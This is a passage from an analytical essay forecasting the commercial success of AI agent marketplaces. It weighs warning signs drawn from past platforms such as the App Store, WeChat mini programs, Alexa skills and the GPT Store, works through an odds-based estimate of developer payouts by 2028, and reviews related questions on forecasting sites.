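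**Retention.** iPhone apps and early mini programs also had low retention, but the App Store overcame it because people tried so many apps. A more useful measure is therefore the share of people who end up keeping at least one third-party listing. At Alexa's 3% retention rate, a person would have to try 23 skills for an even chance of keeping one. Only a marketplace's owner can measure this share directly, and no agent marketplace has published it.

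**Listings without use.** A forecaster can check this sign from the owner's announcements alone, by seeing whether they give the number of people who used outside listings in a stated period. The owner knows this number and has good reason to publish it if it is high, because expectations influence who joins. Apple published downloads and payments, WeChat published daily users, and Facebook showed the active users of each app in its directory. Amazon, Facebook's Messenger team and OpenAI mostly published counts of skills, bots and GPTs. Silence about use was the best of the eight signs, though it doesn't prove that use is low, since an owner may want to hide figures from competitors. *OpenAI’s Chatbot App Store Is Off to a Slow Start* (Palazzolo) reported the GPT Store's low use within months of its opening.

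**Pay.** This sign depends on when developers could first charge customers and how much of their income came from the platform's owner instead. Apple's developers sold apps from the first day. Alexa developers couldn't sell anything inside a skill until 2018 and got most of their income from Amazon's rewards, while GPT builders got a small payment pilot. Facebook Platform is the exception among the failures, because its developers could carry advertising or sell things from the launch, and a few did very well.

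**Distribution.** The ideal measure is the share of a listing's new users who arrive other than by browsing or searching the store. Developers can sometimes calculate this, but outsiders usually can't. WeChat showed this warning sign when it launched mini programs with no entry point in the app, but it loosened its rules in March 2017. Weak distribution at launch is therefore much less worrying than weak distribution that the owner leaves unfixed for a year.

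**Absorption.** To measure absorption, a forecaster can list a store's 50 most popular items and check a year later how many duplicate something the owner now offers. Apple rejected Podcaster for duplicating iTunes in the App Store's first year, but the store thrived. Absorption can ruin a developer without hurting the platform, so it is a better warning sign for developers than for people forecasting the platform's success.

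**Rule changes.** Claussen and colleagues' before-and-after comparison of app use on Facebook is a good model for measuring this sign. Only Facebook clearly cut its developers' reach, and one case can't show how well the sign predicts failure. Whether a platform tightens or loosens its rules still seems worth watching, since WeChat began with tight rules and relaxed them, while Facebook did the reverse.

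**Partners.** This measure is the share of promised partners who are live after, say, 90 days. At most about 30 of more than a million promised Shopify merchants joined Instant Checkout. The shortfall became public only weeks before Instant Checkout ended, and no other case offers a comparison.

**Concentration.** Use is heavily concentrated on Facebook and among custom GPTs, but this fails as a warning sign for a whole platform because successful and growing ecosystems seem to show the same pattern. Apple has not published its figure, but most of WeChat's mini programs had too few ratings to display a score, which suggests that they had few users. Among growing ecosystems, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* reports that ten listings account for 65% of the 99 million monthly installations the site could measure. Concentration is still the best reason for an individual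 developer to expect little income.

### Updating by odds

To combine a base rate with a sign, a forecaster can turn the probability into odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule for updating is then a single multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A forecast of success uses the inverse of the table's ratio, which is the share of successes that show the sign divided by the share of failures that do. Late developer pay has a ratio of 2.5 for failure, so its ratio for success is 0.4. If the starting probability of success is 20%, the sign lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.1, and the probability becomes 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%.

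A second sign can multiply the odds again only if it adds new information. Alexa skills, Messenger bots and the GPT Store all had both late pay and an owner that was silent about use, and weak demand could have caused both. Multiplying by both full ratios, 0.4 and 0.375, would lower a 20% probability to less than 4%, which is too confident. The usual remedy is to move the second ratio closer to 1, but eight cases are too few to calculate exactly how much closer.

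### A worked forecast

The question is whether, by 31 December 2028, any agent marketplace operator will report having paid outside developers at least $1 billion in twelve months, not counting payments for general cloud software.

The wording needs some tightening before anyone can score it. The report should be a company filing, press release or on-the-record executive statement. Two cumulative totals a year apart would also count. Payments for agents, agent tools and agent skills count, but sales of ordinary software and physical goods do not. Software companies are adding agents to existing applications, and if a store counted all those sales as agent sales, it could pass $1 billion without any change in what customers buy. Products on sale before the store opened should therefore not count unless customers pay separately for the agent.

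Salesforce's AgentExchange opened in March 2025 and will be three years and nine months old at the deadline. Of the eight earlier cases, only Apple clearly reached $1 billion a year that quickly. It paid developers more than $2.5 billion in the App Store's first three years. At the first month's pace, they would have received about $250 million in the first year, so payments must have passed $1 billion in at least one of the next two. Facebook probably reached $1 billion a year in 2011, thanks to Zynga, but that was more than four years after its platform opened. One case in eight gives a base rate of 20% under the rule of succession.

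Zynga's example also shows that a yes is easier to reach than it sounds. One very successful developer could be enough, even with high concentration and tiny incomes for almost everyone else.

**Pay.** OpenAI has the largest audience of any company with an agent marketplace but still has no general scheme for paying plugin developers. Shipper counted the apps of October 2025 as OpenAI's third attempt at an app store, and none of the three opened with a way to charge users inside ChatGPT for digital products. Stores such as AWS Marketplace do sell software for outside firms. Because this sign applies to OpenAI but not to AWS, the author's estimate for it is 0.6, milder than the 0.4 from the cases.

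**Listings without use.** Late in 2026 this sign is present almost everywhere. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products, but OpenAI has published no figure for plugin use. AWS and Microsoft have published counts of partners, apps and agents. The author's estimate is 0.7, because this sign overlaps with the first.

The few direct measurements of spending have found small amounts. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* tracks services that agents can call and pay for. In the 30 days to 5 December 2026 it recorded 3.33 million calls, worth $87,487 at the providers' published prices. At that rate, a year's calls would be worth about $1.1 million, roughly a thousandth of the $1 billion in the question. These amounts are not actual income, and the call counts come from the providers. The total also leaves out ChatGPT and the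 business stores, so it covers only one part of the market.

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes more activity in the same part of the market, based on a report by the research firm Chainalysis. Agents had made more than 138 million payments on the blockchain Base by October, and people were adding money to their agents' accounts after the first deposit. Repeat funding is the right sort of evidence because it measures whether people come back. But the number of payments is less informative than their value. At the average price of a call on AgentMarketIndex, about 2.6 cents, 138 million payments would be worth $3.6 million. Payment counts are also unstable. AgentMarketIndex recorded 414,000 payments in its latest week, down from 559,000 the week before, and one service accounted for 60% of them.

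**Distribution.** This sign has improved because agents now choose among installed tools themselves and OpenAI has again promised that ChatGPT will recommend apps. Half of the failures lacked distribution outside the store, and neither success lacked it for long, so its presence gives a ratio of 1.5 in favour of success. The author keeps that figure, though the new recommendations may work no better than the ones OpenAI described a year earlier.

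OpenAI is also absorbing more. In September it introduced its own apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which Shipper describes as meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. In November it launched a sales product that, EconoTimes reported, draws on partners such as Salesforce and HubSpot. Absorption gets no multiplier because it barely separated past successes from failures.

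The wording of the question requires two adjustments. First, any operator can make it come true, and there are at least five serious ones. If five stores each had an independent 14% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 50%. Their chances are not independent, since all of them depend on whether businesses and consumers start paying outsiders for agents. The author estimates that having several operators doubles the odds. Second, the operator has to publish the figure and separate agents from other software, which AWS and Microsoft have not done. The author's estimate for that is 0.5.

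| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 1 case in 8 | | 0.250 | 20% |
| Late or missing developer pay | 0.6 (author's estimate) | 0.150 | 13% |
| Owners report listings, not use | 0.7 (author's estimate) | 0.105 | 10% |
| Better distribution | 1.5 (from the cases) | 0.158 | 14% |
| Any operator counts | 2 (author's estimate) | 0.315 | 24% |
| The operator must publish the figure | 0.5 (author's estimate) | 0.158 | 14% |

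The result is 14%. Other reasonable choices move it a long way:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Base rate from the five conversational platforms only (14%) | 10% |
| Facebook counted as reaching $1 billion in time (30%) | 21% |
| Nothing in the past is comparable (50%) | 39% |
| Ratios for the first two signs taken straight from the cases (0.4 and 0.375) | 5% |
| The two unfavourable signs ignored | 27% |
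| Several operators give no advantage | 7% |
| The publishing requirement is no obstacle | 24% |

The choice of base rate affects the forecast at least as much as any warning sign. Someone who rejects all the past cases still forecasts below 40%. The author's range is 5% to 25%.

The best argument for a higher number is that $1 billion is small relative to the audience. Customers would have to spend about $1.43 billion a year to leave $1 billion after a 30% commission, or $1.19 for each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users. App Store customers spent about $6 each per year in the store's first three years. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) reported that companies such as Adobe would be able to offer their software within ChatGPT. A few large sellers could bring in that much if OpenAI let them charge users there, but Adobe's existing subscriptions would not count.

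The main argument for a lower estimate is the short time left. The twelve months have to begin by the start of January 2028, which is 13 months away. A store that started paying developers at the end of 2027 would need a first year like the App Store's second or third. If OpenAI announces a working payment scheme in the first half of 2027, the 0.6 should go back to 1, which raises the estimate to 21%. If it also publishes good figures for repeat use, the 0.7 should be removed too, which raises the estimate to 27%. If no operator has reported even $100 million a year by January 2028, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

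### What forecasting sites ask

Prediction markets and forecasting sites would be a useful check on this estimate, but none seems to have a question about what agent marketplaces pay outside developers. The questions they do have are mostly about OpenAI itself.

The closest one, shown on the market tracker Struct, was on whether OpenAI would build a commission on transactions into one of its models by the end of 2025. Referral fees and marketplace fees both counted, as did a release limited to one region or group of users. Eighty people traded a total of about $26,000 on it, so its price carried little information. Instant Checkout, with its small fee for shops, appears to meet the terms. But the terms didn't require anyone to use the feature, so a correct bet would not have shown whether people would shop in a chatbot.

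Manifold's *OpenAI reaches $100B revenue in 2028?* stood at 57%. The market is about OpenAI's revenue, not developers' income, but it gives a sense of scale. If OpenAI took in $100 billion and passed 1% of it on to developers, the $1 billion question would resolve yes.

A Metaculus (2025) question related to reach asked whether, on a certain day in August 2025, the site's own forecasters would put the chance of OpenAI passing 15 million business users before 2030 above 98%. The 49 participants gave this a 35% chance, and it resolved yes. Their Brier score was 0.42, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50%. One question can't establish how well forecasters predict platform outcomes, but this one illustrates how easily a question can stop being about the platform itself, because it asked about other forecasters' opinions four days later.

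A question on developer pay would be more useful than any of these, and it could be asked at $10 million and $100 million as well as $1 billion. Answers at all three thresholds, with the same deadline and the same rules for relabelled software, would show whether forecasters expect agent marketplaces to do as poorly as Alexa skills, as well as Facebook Platform in a good year, or somewhere in between.
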